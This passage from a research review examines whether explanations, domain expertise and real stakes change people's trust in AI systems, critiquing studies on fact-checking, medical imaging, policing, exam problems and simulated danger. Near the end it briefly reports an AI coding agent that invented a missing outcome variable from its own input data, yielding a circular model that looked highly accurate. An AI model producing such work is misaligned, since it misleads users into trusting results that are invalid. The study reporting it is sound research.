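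Participants' general trust in technology, reported before they read about either system, correlated with their trust in the pancake robot at 0.52 and in the drone at 0.38. This fits the prediction that people with little information about a system will base their trust mostly on their existing attitudes. Differences in those attitudes make the effect of an explanation harder to detect in a comparison between groups.

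### Did the documents make explanations redundant?

Participants in the fact-checking experiment could check whether the AI was right about windmills by opening the documents, which contained the answer and were one click away. Those who read them could notice that the AI had misunderstood a claim and trust it less, with or without an explanation.

The click data support this idea. In the group without explanations, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. Almost everyone in the group without explanations who described how they had decided mentioned the documents. They seem to have used the documents as a substitute for explanations. However, when participants said what each decision was based on, the three groups named the documents about equally often, in 65% to 71% of cases. People with explanations may have found what they needed in one document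 and left the rest unopened.

If the documents did make the explanations redundant, the result may not apply to ordinary chatbots, which often put their sources behind links. Warren and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people followed such links only 10% to 28% of the time. Someone who never opens a source has only the explanation to go on, so it could affect their trust more and mislead them more easily.

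The experiment can't confirm this, because every participant had access to the documents. To test it, researchers would need to hide the documents from half of each group. If explanations then raised trust only among people without the documents, redundancy would account well for the original result. If trust stayed the same among those people too, the documents were probably not the reason.

### Could opposite effects have cancelled out?

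A good explanation should sometimes lower trust. The AI in the fact-checking experiment was wrong half the time, so someone who understood its reasoning ought to have trusted it less. One participant wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." Another might have been impressed by the quotations and numbered points, and trusted the AI more. Opposite changes like these could cancel out and leave average trust the same.

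The same thing could happen within one person. Suppose an explanation raises someone's trust by two points each time the AI is right and lowers it by two each time the AI is wrong. After four right verdicts and four wrong ones, their trust would be back where it started. The questionnaire came only after the last claim, so it would not record these changes.

But if explanations had exposed many errors that people would otherwise have missed, they should have widened the gap between people's use of right and wrong verdicts. That gap was almost the same in all three groups. This result doesn't support cancellation, but it doesn't rule it out either, because people may have spotted the errors just as well by reading the documents. A trust rating after each claim, like those Srinivasan and Thomason collected, would give a clearer answer.

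### What the questionnaire could register

A questionnaire can also hide an effect by averaging it with answers that people have no reason to change. Two of the ten statements in the fact-checking questionnaire are about whether the developers had good intentions, and an explanation of how many calories are in a scone gives no information about that. In the egg game, the score for developers' intentions stayed at 3.4 while other parts of the trust score rose.

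Suppose an explanation improves people's opinion of the AI's competence, and their answers to the two statements about competence each rise by half a point. If the other eight answers stay the same, the total rises by one point, or about 0.12 standard deviations. Researchers would need more than 1,100 people in each group to detect this in the total, but far fewer if they analysed the competence statements separately.

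The questionnaire did pick up some differences between people. Scores were higher among those who used the AI's explanations more (r = 0.26) and lower among those who used the documents more. But that doesn't prove it would register a change caused by an explanation. The researchers could have tested this by giving another group a much more accurate AI. If trust had risen sharply in that group, the small differences between the other groups would have been more informative.

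### What about expertise and stakes?

All three groups in the fact-checking experiment were lay people, so the results can't show whether experts would have responded differently. Lack of expertise might explain why the groups did not differ, but this explanation is less plausible here than it would be for loan applications. Participants could learn from the documents that the windmill claim rested on a misrepresented quote, without knowing anything about wind power. The main results also did not depend on whether participants had come across a claim before the experiment, although recognising a claim is not the same as knowing the subject.

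Expertise might still have helped participants judge the documents, because a specialist would have had better ways to tell whether a document was reliable. The researchers had removed the source names, and some participants tried to guess reliability from a document's wording or its use of statistics.

The pancake robot result is harder to attribute to lack of expertise alone. Most adults understand why a cook would wait until a pancake is ready before flipping it, yet explanations did not clearly raise trust. Because each group was so small, this is only modest evidence that there are other causes.

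The stakes were also uniformly low. Nobody in the fact-checking experiment would have had to correct a false story or apologise to a reader. Choosing to do more research took almost no effort, because participants only had to explain the choice and didn't have to do the research. A real fact-checker who rejected every doubtful verdict would soon run out of time.

However, about 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, even though they were paid a fixed fee. If explanations failed to raise trust because people weren't trying, we would expect more signs of carelessness.

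But people can work hard at a task without being vulnerable. If trust requires vulnerability, as some definitions hold, participants were only giving their opinion of an AI that could not harm them. The same explanation might make an editor who risked a lawsuit more willing to publish the AI's verdict, or much less willing, and an experiment in which participants have nothing to lose can't show which.

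## Does trust formation need domain expertise?

People who say that trust needs expertise may mean that novices cannot form trust in an AI system at all, so their questionnaire answers reflect only a general attitude to technology. Or they may mean that novices do form trust, but base it on information such as a stated accuracy figure or the look of an explanation, rather than the information experts use.

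These claims predict different things. Suppose the crowd worker tries two loan tools, one advertised as 90% accurate and the other as 60%. If novices cannot form trust, he will rate both the same. If they form it from different information, he will rate the 90% tool higher, but he will still rate two tools equally if they differ only in whether their reasoning would make sense to a lender. Equal trust in explained and unexplained outputs fits both claims, so it can't show which is right.

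### What counts as expertise?

Researchers use "expertise" for several things that need not go together. Domain expertise is knowledge of the subject a decision is about. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) recruited people with at least a year of university courses in entomology, the study of insects. Familiarity with a single question is narrower. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people before each exam problem whether they knew the answer, might be able to work it out, or couldn't solve it.

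People's self-rated knowledge of a subject may be higher or lower than their actual knowledge. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) averaged each person's 28 self-ratings into one score. Knowledge of AI is separate from both, since someone can know a lot about AI and nothing about the subject.

The loan officer has years of domain expertise, but she may never have seen an application from a beekeeper and may not know how a machine-learning model works. A computer scientist doing crowd work may understand the model but know little about lending. Studies can easily confuse these kinds of knowledge. Most of the novices in Nourani and colleagues' experiment were studying computing, so they probably knew more about AI than the insect experts did. Knowledge of either insects or AI could therefore have produced a difference between the groups.

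### First impressions of an insect classifier

Nourani and colleagues asked 111 people to review 40 photographs of insects and similar animals, each with a name that appeared to come from an image classifier. An entomologist on the team had actually written the names and highlighted the parts of each picture that she would use to identify the animal. Nineteen of the names (47.5%) were right. About half of each group saw all the right names first, and the rest saw all the wrong ones first. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five pictures and received no feedback.

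The order of right and wrong names strongly affected experienced participants' trust. Those who saw the right names first began with fairly high trust, which fell as the errors appeared, and 21 of the 28 described this fall in their own words. Those who saw the errors first began with low trust, and it stayed low even though the last 19 names were all right. Only 8 of these 27 mentioned any rise in trust. One had noticed the improvement but thought the earlier mistakes "were too scandalous" to forgive.

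Novices' trust did not differ significantly between the two orders. On a final questionnaire, they reported more trust than experienced participants did, and they overestimated the system's accuracy in both orders.

Without feedback, people who can't tell right names from wrong ones would behave this way. Nourani and colleagues suggest that novices might respond as the experts did if they could recognise the errors. If so, expertise matters here only because it helps people notice mistakes, and telling novices the right answers might have much the same effect.

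The experiment doesn't show that novices are unable to form trust. The novices gave a poor classifier fairly high ratings, so they had some attitude towards it. They may have brought that attitude with them or formed it from the neat highlights on the pictures. The results can't show which, because every participant saw the highlights.

### What doctors and students looked at

In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) examined what people base their trust on. They call an explanation faithful if it correctly shows what drove the model's answer, and aligned if it points to what a knowledgeable person would look at. If a loan tool decides by postcode but displays an explanation about missed payments, the explanation is aligned but unfaithful.

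Their participants were 22 doctors and 22 computer science students. In one task, models sorted chest X-rays into pneumonia and collapsed lungs, and the doctors were the experts. In another, models sorted monarch butterflies into males and females. The researchers taught only the students what to look for, so the students were the experts. In a third task, they taught both groups to tell monarchs from a similar species.

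Each task had four images, supposedly from four different models that were all 97% accurate. Highlights marked the areas the model supposedly used, and a score near 0 or near 1 indicated how faithful the explanation was. Participants then recommended or rejected the model on a scale from −2 to 2. Han and colleagues call this rating trust, though it is closer to an intention to use the model than to an attitude.

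The table shows how much each property raised the average recommendation in the two tasks where the groups' knowledge differed:

| Participants and task | Alignment, if faithful | Alignment, if unfaithful | Faithfulness, if aligned | Faithfulness, if unaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, X-rays (experts) | 1.81 | 1.11 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Students, butterflies (taught) | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
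| Doctors, butterflies (untaught) | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Students, X-rays (laypeople) | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.09 |

Doctors cared a great deal whether the highlights fell on the right part of a lung but hardly at all whether they fell on the right part of a butterfly, while students did the reverse. Each group knew about only one of the tasks, so general differences between doctors and students can't explain the pattern. Just learning that male monarchs have black spots on their hindwings and thinner veins was enough to change what students looked for in an explanation.

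Han and colleagues also conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Only one of four tests was significant, the one with doctors judging butterflies. Students judging X-rays hardly responded to either property, and responded to faithfulness less than the doctors did. At least one student tried to use faithfulness, writing that they had used the score for the lungs because they didn't know whether the highlighted area was correct.

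Han and colleagues report the wrong significance threshold. Because they ran 36 tests, they divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by 36, which gives 0.0014, but they print 0.0001. Several results they count as significant, including the only one for laypeople, would miss the printed threshold, but all of them pass the correct one.

The description of who counted as a layperson is also doubtful. Han and colleagues write that they kept only laypeople who had misclassified all four images. Someone guessing between two options would get all four wrong one time in 16, yet the published averages imply that 20 of the 22 doctors and all 22 students qualified. Han and colleagues more likely removed only the people who got all four right.

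Expertise did not make the doctors' judgements entirely sound. Even when the explanation was unfaithful, alignment raised their recommendations by 1.11 points, about 60% of its effect when the explanation was faithful. An unfaithful explanation reveals very little about the model, so whether it points to the right part of the lung should hardly matter. The loan officer could make the same mistake with the tool that decides by postcode, because its explanation about missed payments would look sensible to her. The crowd worker might be less prone to this error, as he has no firm idea of what a sensible explanation would contain.

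### Police officers and lay users

Experiments with experts of any kind are rare, with only two among the 22 in Raees and Papangelis's review. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few that varied explanations among both experts and novices.

Participants chose which of several places on a map the police should patrol. They read invented notes from a police officer's diary and an intelligence unit, made a choice, saw an AI's recommendation and made a final choice. Depending on the group, the recommendation came with no explanation, a text explanation, a visual one or both. After each of eight rounds, participants rated their trust from −100 to 100.

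The first study had 12 retired Dutch police officers. Average trust was 61 among those who saw both text and visuals, and 41 among the others. Mehrotra and colleagues later call this a significant increase, but they report only averages for this study and no statistical test. The officers were spread over four groups, so the higher average comes from about three people.

The second study had 180 lay participants from Prolific, 45 in each group. They rated explanations of the recommendations as more useful when these included visuals, with or without text, but the type of explanation had no significant effect on their trust (p = 0.48). As a rough estimate, an experiment with groups of this size can reliably detect a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations between two groups, so this one could easily have missed a smaller effect.

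The reported statistics also show that the analysis treated 1,440 ratings as independent, although each person gave eight. This makes a false positive more likely, so the difference in usefulness may be less certain than it looks. The difference was small in any case, since the published F value implies that the type of explanation accounted for less than 1% of the variation in usefulness, not the 20% that Mehrotra and colleagues report. Even this lenient analysis found no difference in trust.

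The two studies are weak evidence that explanations can raise experts' trust but not novices', because there were very few officers and the groups differed in much more than knowledge of policing. The officers were between 65 and 70 years old, scored higher on AI literacy and began with a more favourable view of such systems. They also had little chance to use their expertise. Everyone received the same notes, and the researchers decided in advance which choices would count as correct because nobody can know for certain where a patrol would do most good.

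Expertise may also give people objections that no explanation can answer. One officer thought it "fundamentally wrong" to use AI for predictive policing at all. Explaining why the AI chose a particular street would not address that. In Lee and See's terms, the officer objected to the system's purpose, while the explanations were about its process.

### Knowing the answer to a single problem

Palod and colleagues wanted participants who could follow an explanation but usually couldn't check the answer. They recruited 125 high-school graduates through Prolific and gave each eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. A language model had answered half of each person's problems correctly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

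One group saw only the answer. The others also saw the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), a summary of the trace, an explanation in favour of the answer, or arguments for and against it. The share of correct judgements depended heavily on what participants had said about the problem beforehand:

| What participants saw | "I know the answer" | Might solve it with more time | Cannot solve it |
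|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80% | 47% | 47% |
| Reasoning trace | 64% | 62% | 59% |
| Summary of the trace | 79% | 52% | 57% |
| Explanation in favour | 77% | 61% | 51% |
| Arguments for and against | 62% | 64% | 57% |

Without an explanation, people who didn't know the answer did no better than chance. Averaged over the four types of explanation, explanations raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points among people who might have solved the problem with more time, and by about 9 points among those who couldn't solve it. Among people who claimed to know the answer, explanations lowered accuracy by about 10 points, but this figure is unreliable because the group was small. Values such as 62% and 77% are what 8 and 10 correct judgements out of 13 would give.

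These results count against the idea that people need to know a subject well to learn anything from an explanation. People who couldn't solve a problem still seem to have learned something from reading about it. However, Palod and colleagues chose participants who had studied the subject at school, because people with no background would find every explanation equally opaque.

Explanations may therefore help most for people with intermediate expertise, who know enough to follow an argument but not enough to judge the output without it. This would complicate any comparison of experts with novices. Complete novices might report equal trust in explained and unexplained outputs because they can't judge the explanations, and experts might do the same because they can judge the outputs directly.

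The experiment measured participants' self-reported familiarity with particular problems. People may claim to know an answer more often when the problem is easy, so differences between the problems may explain part of the gap between the columns. The "false trust" in the title is the share of accepted answers that were wrong, rather than an attitude. Palod and colleagues write that traces and one-sided explanations increased it, but by their own figures it was highest among people who saw only the answer, at 47%, compared with 41% to 44% in the other groups.

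The explanation in favour did raise acceptance, from 60% to 74% for right answers and from 54% to 58% for wrong ones. With about 100 wrong answers in each group, the four-point rise could easily be chance.

### People at work

Studies of professionals doing their usual work leave less doubt about their expertise, but have very few participants. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) studied eight people whose job is to mark arousals, brief disruptions of sleep, in overnight recordings. The participants marked recordings alone, with an AI that gave no explanation, and with a version that also showed its confidence and the signals that had most influenced it.

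Mean trust was 7.3 without explanations and 8.8 with them. When participants used the AI to review their own work, their detection of arousals was about 30% better with explanations than without them. Seven of the eight participants were willing to adopt the system with minor or no changes.

This result is what we would expect if explanations work only for expert readers. But the whole difference in trust could come from two people whose ratings each rose by six points. Participants could also see which version disclosed more about how it worked, and may have rated it higher for that reason. No novices did the task, so the study can't show that expertise was the reason. In the egg-cooking game, reported trust also rose among ordinary Prolific users. Kraft and colleagues themselves cite work by Gaube and colleagues (2023) in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations,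 while experienced ones did not benefit significantly.

A study of software security had a different result. Static analysers search source code for security flaws without running it, and developers often dismiss their warnings because they can't interpret them. In *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings*, Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026) had 24 people use two versions of a tool that explains these warnings with a language model. The older version gave the model the warning and a snippet of code. The newer version required the model to look up the rule behind the warning and consult the rest of the project before answering.

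Participants found the newer version easier to use, scoring it 85.0 out of 100 against 77.3 for the older one. They also rated its guidance on what to do next 0.67 points higher on a 5-point scale, though this difference narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. Their trust rose by only 0.04 points.

This result does not clearly refute the view that only novices show no difference in trust, because many of the participants were new to the kind of warning they had to judge. Most knew about programming, and 15 had at least three years of professional development experience, but 14 had never used a static analyser. Ten participants were software developers and one was a security engineer. The others included four students, two researchers and two managers from outside software.

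A bigger problem is that both versions explained every warning, so the study can't show whether practitioners trust explained warnings more than unexplained ones. The similar trust in both versions is therefore only weak evidence against the view that expertise is what makes explanations affect trust. But the study shows that practitioners can find an explanation more helpful without reporting more trust, as the lay participants in the fact-checking experiment did.

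Interviews suggest this happened because participants based their trust on their own reading of the code. They valued the explanation because it took them to the relevant lines quickly. A developer who can check a warning in the code can benefit from a better explanation without changing her opinion of the tool.

But experts don't always rely on their own inspection. At an earlier workshop that Johnson and colleagues ran, six people filled in a survey about the tool. The most experienced respondent gave it the lowest rating for usefulness and the highest for trust, explaining that one trusts the expert system underneath. A novice could trust the tool for the same reason.

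### Do people who know more trust AI more?

Ma and colleagues studied 20 data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers at a large technology company. Participants first rated their trust in AI for data science and their comfort with delegating to it. Each then had 30 minutes to work with an AI coding agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company.

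People who rated their own expertise higher also reported more trust (r = 0.51). With only 20 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.78, so the true correlation could be anywhere from negligible to very strong. This matches the direction of Spillner and colleagues' finding that self-rated knowledge was associated with reported trust but not with reliance. It is the opposite of what Nourani and colleagues found with insects. Han and colleagues also cite four earlier papers in which domain knowledge tended to lower trust, including one on peer-to-peer lending.

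Part of the disagreement may come from how expertise was measured. Ma and colleagues' expertise score uses four ratings for each of seven skills, and one of the four is how often the person does that kind of work with AI. People who use AI often probably trust it more, which would raise the correlation even if knowledge of data science had no effect on trust. Ratings of one's own skill may also reflect confidence as much as knowledge, whereas people are less likely to be wrong about whether they have taken a year of entomology courses.

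How expertise affects trust also depends on the quality of the system. Suppose novices give every loan tool a 5 out of 7, while loan officers give a good tool a 6 and a bad one a 3. A study of the good tool would find that expertise raises trust by one point, and a study of the bad tool would find that it lowers trust by two. The insect classifier was wrong more than half the time, so experts had good reason to trust it less. A single comparison of experts' and novices' average trust therefore can't show whether expertise makes people more or less trusting in general.

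### What does expertise change?

People without domain expertise can form attitudes towards AI systems, and those attitudes can be more favourable than the systems deserve. It is fair to say that these attitudes are not intrinsic trust, which depends on a system's reasoning, because novices don't understand what they are judging. But restricting trust to this kind makes expertise necessary largely by definition, and it doesn't explain why novices answer questionnaires as they do.

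The best-supported finding is that expertise changes what people base their trust on. Han and colleagues produced this effect by teaching people a simple distinction, which is stronger evidence than a comparison of experts and novices, who differ in many other ways. It is less clear what novices use instead. Some of the doctors seem to have used the faithfulness score when judging butterflies, but the students judging X-rays made little use of the same kind of score.

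Expertise can also make trust more accurate, mainly by helping people notice errors, but it does not guarantee accuracy. After a bad start, the insect experts still distrusted a system that had begun to get everything right, and a plausible explanation impressed doctors even when it was unfaithful.

People also have to use what they know. The data in Ma and colleagues' study had no record of who had left the company, so the AI agent tended to invent one from the same information it then used for its predictions. The resulting model looked very accurate but was circular. Two experts realised this about their own models, but no novice did. Another expert, a data scientist, handed the whole job to the AI, chose not to look at its intermediate reasoning and ran out of time before reviewing the result. Participants who reported more trust beforehand were more confident in their finished work (a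 rank correlation of 0.68), but their work was no better than anyone else's.

Lack of expertise is therefore a plausible reason why people trust AI outputs equally with or without explanations when only a specialist could judge the explanation, as with a loan application or an X-ray. It is a less plausible reason for tasks like fact-checking. The direct evidence is thin in both cases, because only one of these studies tested both experts and novices with and without explanations, and it had just 12 experts.

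## Does trust formation need real stakes?

The crowd worker who judges loan applications knows little about lending, but he also has nothing to lose, since no bank loses money if the tool is wrong and he gets his fee either way. Perhaps he gives a loan tool the same trust rating with or without explanations because nothing depends on his opinion. The evidence suggests that people can form an attitude towards an AI system with nothing at stake, and that stakes mainly affect how they act on it. But very little of this evidence comes from people who had something to lose.

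Researchers use "risk" and "stakes" to mean different things. A loan officer faces a real loss because her bonus shrinks if a borrower she approved defaults. A study participant who earns extra money for each right answer misses out on a small gain when she makes a mistake. A participant who reads that lives depend on the decision faces only imagined consequences.

### The argument from vulnerability

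Jacovi and colleagues argue that a person can trust an AI only if they have something to lose. By their definition, a person trusts an AI if they believe it can do a particular job and accept being vulnerable to its actions. Vulnerability requires risk, and people perceive a risk only if they think an outcome is both possible and unwelcome. In their example, a loan officer knows that an AI's credit score could be wrong, and she doesn't want the applicant to default.

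An AI's mistake on an easy question can't harm someone who already knows the answer, because they can ignore it. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that experiments which only ask people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measure neither trust nor trustworthiness. The participants aren't vulnerable to the model, so their answers can't be about trust. Nor do the answers measure trustworthiness, which is a property of the system that an expert can assess without taking any risk, much as a teacher marks a student's work. By the same reasoning, the participants can't distrust the model, since distrust means refusing to be vulnerable to it.

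To illustrate how many tasks fall short, Jacovi and colleagues sorted seven datasets from a benchmark for explainable language models by how much effort each task takes a person and how serious a mistake would be. They estimated effort roughly by text length, with a threshold of about 774 tokens (words or parts of words), or a few minutes' reading. Only two or three datasets involved enough effort and high enough stakes. In one of these, people read a clinical trial report, averaging 4,761 tokens, and decide what effect the treatment had. In a dataset that fell short on both criteria, people judge how two sentences relate to each other, and the text averages only 16 tokens.

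The argument is most convincing for people who don't need the AI. The crowd worker needs it because he can't judge loans himself, but he loses nothing if the answer is wrong. So whether his rating counts as trust depends only on whether trust requires a possible loss.

### Can trust come before the risk?

An attitude can exist before the risk it concerns, just as someone can trust a friend to look after their children before they ever need a babysitter. Suppose the loan officer spends a week watching a new tool assess old applications whose outcomes the bank already knows. Nothing depends on its answers, and by Friday she thinks it is excellent. On Monday, the bank starts using it for real applications. Her opinion hasn't changed since Friday, so it would be odd to say she only began to trust the tool on Monday.

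Jacovi and colleagues could reply that on Friday she only believed the tool was trustworthy, and that this belief became trust once she accepted the risk. This reply is consistent, but it weakens their conclusion about questionnaires. The belief that an AI is trustworthy is one of the two parts of their definition of trust. A questionnaire on a trivial task might measure that belief when nothing is at stake, even if it can't measure trust in their full sense.

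A definition also can't show what causes the attitude. Whether explanations improved the loan officer's opinion of the tool during the trial week doesn't depend on what we call that opinion.

People's trust ratings can respond to a system's quality even when nothing is at stake. In the questionnaire study by Scharowski and colleagues, participants only watched videos, yet they trusted the accurate chatbot far more than the inaccurate one. A lack of stakes therefore can't be the only reason ratings stay the same with and without explanations. However, the inaccurate chatbot's mistakes were obvious, and people may need a reason to pay attention before they notice anything subtler.

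### Meaning, cause and action

Trust might need stakes in three ways. Stakes could be part of what the word "trust" means. They could help cause the attitude of trust, for instance by making people examine an AI more carefully. Or they could affect only whether people act on that attitude.

Suppose researchers offer the crowd worker a large bonus for each correct decision. If stakes are only part of the meaning of trust, his ratings will stay the same, although the researchers may now be justified in calling them ratings of trust. If stakes help to cause trust, his ratings should change, and the tool's explanations might begin to affect them. If stakes only affect action, his ratings will stay the same, but he will accept fewer, or perhaps more, recommendations without checking them.

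Arguments about stakes often shift between these ideas. Stuck, Tomlinson and Walker (2022), in *The importance of incorporating risk into human-automation trust*, observe that researchers have repeatedly treated risk as a component of trust. They ask two questions that including risk in a definition of trust does not answer: what role risk plays, and which of its elements, such as how much risk a person perceives, affect trust.

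### Can a bonus stand in for risk?

*Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (Miller, 2022) applies the vulnerability argument to the design of experiments. Miller, who also worked on the paper with Jacovi, holds that people don't need to trust a tool to rely on it when they risk nothing. This would be true of the crowd worker if he accepted every recommendation because he had nothing to lose. To measure trust through behaviour, researchers must therefore give participants something to lose, make sure they know about it and let them choose whether to rely on the AI.

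Laboratory participants can usually go back to their normal lives whatever happens in the experiment. Miller therefore accepts modest substitutes for risk, such as a bonus on top of the basic payment or points in a game. He admits that missing a small bonus is nothing like undergoing an invasive medical treatment, but argues that it is still a risk and that experiments with bonuses measure trust. He also warns against applying the results of these experiments to high-stakes decisions.

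Miller cites evidence that small rewards affect behaviour. Amir and colleagues (2012) found that small bonuses changed people's decisions in economic games, even on an anonymous crowd-work platform. Bradler and colleagues (2019) found that bonuses increased output on both a simple task and a creative one. In one of Miller's own experiments, which was designed as a game, participants set up an unofficial leaderboard, and others then asked to play again without pay to improve their rank.

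These results show that rewards motivate people, but not that they make people vulnerable in the way trust is supposed to require. Someone working for a bonus may read explanations more carefully, so any change in their trust could come from the extra attention rather than the possible loss. Miller describes a design that would avoid this problem, in which a participant plays a borrower whose bonus depends on how someone else uses the algorithm to decide on her loan. She is exposed to the algorithm's mistakes but can't earn the bonus by trying harder.

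The leaderboard also weakens the claim that participants without performance pay have nothing to lose. If people will play for points alone, some crowd workers on a fixed fee probably care about being right too. Jacovi and colleagues define risk by what the person perceives, so an experimenter can't rule out risk just from the payment scheme.

Some experiments on AI advice, including those by Palod and colleagues and by Peters and Scharlau, paid participants for performance. But each experiment offered everyone the same terms, so the results don't show what effect the pay had. To measure that, researchers would have to compare people who were offered different amounts.

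### How stakes can change reliance but not trust

The rule for when to check an AI's answer is to accept it unchecked when the expected loss from an error is smaller than the effort of checking. This rule shows how people could trust an AI as much as before but rely on it less.

Suppose a person thinks the AI has a 70% chance of being right (p = 0.7), and checking its answer takes effort equivalent to a loss of 0.4 (c = 0.4). If an error means a loss of 1, the expected loss from accepting the answer is 0.3, which is less than c, so the person accepts it. If an error means a loss of 10, the expected loss is 3, so they check. Their trust has not changed, because they still think the AI is right 70% of the time.

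The same rule suggests that the size of the stakes affects how well trust predicts behaviour. Imagine five people who think an AI is right 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95% of the time. A check costs each of them 0.4:

| Loss from an error | Belief needed to accept unchecked | How many of the five accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Any | 5 |
| 1 | Above 60% | 4 |
| 2 | Above 80% | 2 |
| 10 | Above 96% | 0 |

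When the loss from an error is 0.3, checking is worse than even a certain error, so everyone accepts the answer and trust makes no difference. When the loss is 10, everyone checks, so trust again makes no difference. Trust affects behaviour only at the stakes in between. An experiment with trivial stakes could therefore find a weak link between trust and reliance even if its questionnaire measured trust perfectly. Raising the stakes would strengthen the link, but only up to a point.

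Checking gives people evidence about the AI, so it can change their trust, which the rule treats as fixed. If the loan officer checks ten recommendations and finds four mistakes, she will probably trust the tool less, whereas if she had accepted all ten, she might not have learned about the mistakes for months. Higher stakes could therefore change trust indirectly, by leading people to check and so discover how good the AI is. This would work only for people who can recognise a mistake, so the crowd worker might check every application without learning how reliable the tool is.

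### Seventy metres up

One virtual-reality experiment tested whether danger changes trust, behaviour or both. Its 65 participants played engineers repairing a transmitter on another planet. Before each repair, they had to diagnose the state of the atmosphere and coat a ramp with the right protective alloy. If they chose wrongly, the ramp began to crack as they walked along it, and anyone who didn't get back in time fell for a second and a half. Each participant did some rounds with the ramp half a metre above the ground and others with it 70 metres up.

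An automatic aid helped with the diagnosis. For 34 participants, it gave the exact condition of the atmosphere. For the other 31, it only narrowed down the possibilities, so they had to read some of the instruments themselves. Both versions were always right. The researchers told participants that the aid was very reliable but that they should always verify its diagnosis for their own safety.

Participants felt that the 70-metre ramp was riskier, but their trust in the aid did not differ significantly between the two heights. However, people who received an exact diagnosis checked more of the relevant instruments at 70 metres than near the ground. They checked less as the experiment went on, and this decline was steeper near the ground.

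The result fits the checking rule because people checked more when a mistake would be worse, even though they did not report less trust. However, the design made a difference in trust hard to find. Each person rated the same aid at both heights, and it never made a mistake at either, so they had little reason to rate it differently. Comparing people who had each experienced only one height would have better tested whether danger affects how trust forms.

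The behavioural result has weaknesses too. Participants were told to verify every diagnosis, so their checks partly measure obedience, and the researchers excluded three people who never checked at all. Height may also make people more careful in general, whatever they think of the aid. The group with the simpler aid did not check more at 70 metres, but they had to read the instruments anyway, which left them less room to increase their checking.

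Nobody in this experiment faced a real loss. The fall was simulated, and participants could take off the headset at any time. Still, they saw the drop, which is probably more frightening than reading about one.

### The threat of a longer session

Other researchers have used participants' time as the stake. Chancey, Handley and colleagues (2016), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, put 88 people in either a high-risk or a low-risk group and told the high-risk group that a poor performance would prolong the experiment without extra pay. Everyone did a flight task while a second system warned them of problems. The system was right either 90% or 60% of the time, and its mistakes were mostly false alarms for some participants and mostly missed problems for others.

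Chancey and colleagues then tested whether the system's errors, such as false alarms, affected people's responses by changing their trust in it. They found this pattern for some components of trust, but only in the high-risk group. One component was people's view of the system's purpose, which helped explain whether they acted on its alarms.

This is the most direct evidence that stakes affect how trust becomes action. It also fits the lower end of the checking table, where trust has no effect on behaviour until people have enough to lose. But if the groups were of equal size, each had only 44 people. With groups that small, a link that is about equally strong in both can easily be significant in only one. The researchers also measured trust rather than manipulating it, so something else may have influenced both trust and behaviour.

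Two earlier experiments that did not vary risk found no sign that trust explained how a system's errors affected behaviour. One of them, by Wiczorek and Manzey (2010), tied participants' pay to their performance, so performance pay may be too weak a substitute for risk, or the experiments may have differed in some other important way.

Another flight-simulator experiment used a similar threat to test whether risk changes trust itself. Participants had to keep a moving target centred on a screen while they watched engine gauges with help from a warning system that was right 70% of the time. The researchers told half of the 40 participants that they would have to repeat the experiment if they performed poorly. This was not true, but it raised perceived risk, which averaged 44 in this group and 30 in the other on a scale from 5 to 60.

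The experiment did not establish whether the threat changed overall trust. For ratings of the system's performance, the data were only 1.7 times as likely if risk had no effect as if it had one, which is close to even. There was better evidence that the threat changed how trust responded to workload:

| Group | Trust in the system's performance, easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 46.3 | 42.8 |
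| Threat of a repeat | 45.2 | 48.5 |

When they were busier, people who faced no threat trusted the system a little less, while people who faced one trusted it a little more. The data were 4.6 times as likely if this pattern exists as if it doesn't. The researchers had suspected that people with nothing to lose neglect the gauges when they are busy and so misjudge the warning system, but eye tracking found no substantial difference in how long people looked at the gauges. The pattern is only a hint that stakes can influence trust as an attitude, because the analysis included just 38 people and the proposed reason was not supported.

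### Dangers that people only imagine

Experiments with imagined dangers have had mixed results. Perkins and colleagues (2010) asked participants to plan a route with an automatic aid, and they relied on it less when the scenario described more road hazards. In a military navigation task by Lyons and Stokes (2012), participants relied more on an automated tool than on a human adviser when the scenario described a high risk of attack.

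The second result may have had little to do with risk. In the high-risk condition, the human adviser always recommended a route that contradicted the record of past attacks, without explaining why. Participants therefore had good reason to prefer the tool, whatever they thought of automation in general.

Pearson and colleagues (2016) built on this work with 126 participants, who had to choose the safest route for a convoy after an automated tool and a human gave them conflicting advice. Trust in the human rose with perceived risk, and trust in the automation fell as participants' workload increased. These experiments give no reason to expect that danger consistently pushes people towards or away from automation. When a mistake seems more serious, people may look for the best adviser available, whether human or automated.

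### From course schedules to blood clots

Two recent studies come close to comparing an everyday decision with a medical one. In both, participants judged a human expert who worked with or without AI. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 157 people on Prolific to play students planning next semester's courses. Their advisor worked either alone, with an AI that the advisor could ask for a check, or with an AI that monitored the session automatically. For some participants, the advisor missed an invalid course until the AI or a rule book revealed the problem. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule.

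The advisor's mistakes lowered participants' trust in the advisor on every measure and made them less willing to use the advisor again. The mistakes did not significantly change trust in the AI. Whether and how an AI was involved made no significant difference to trust in anyone.

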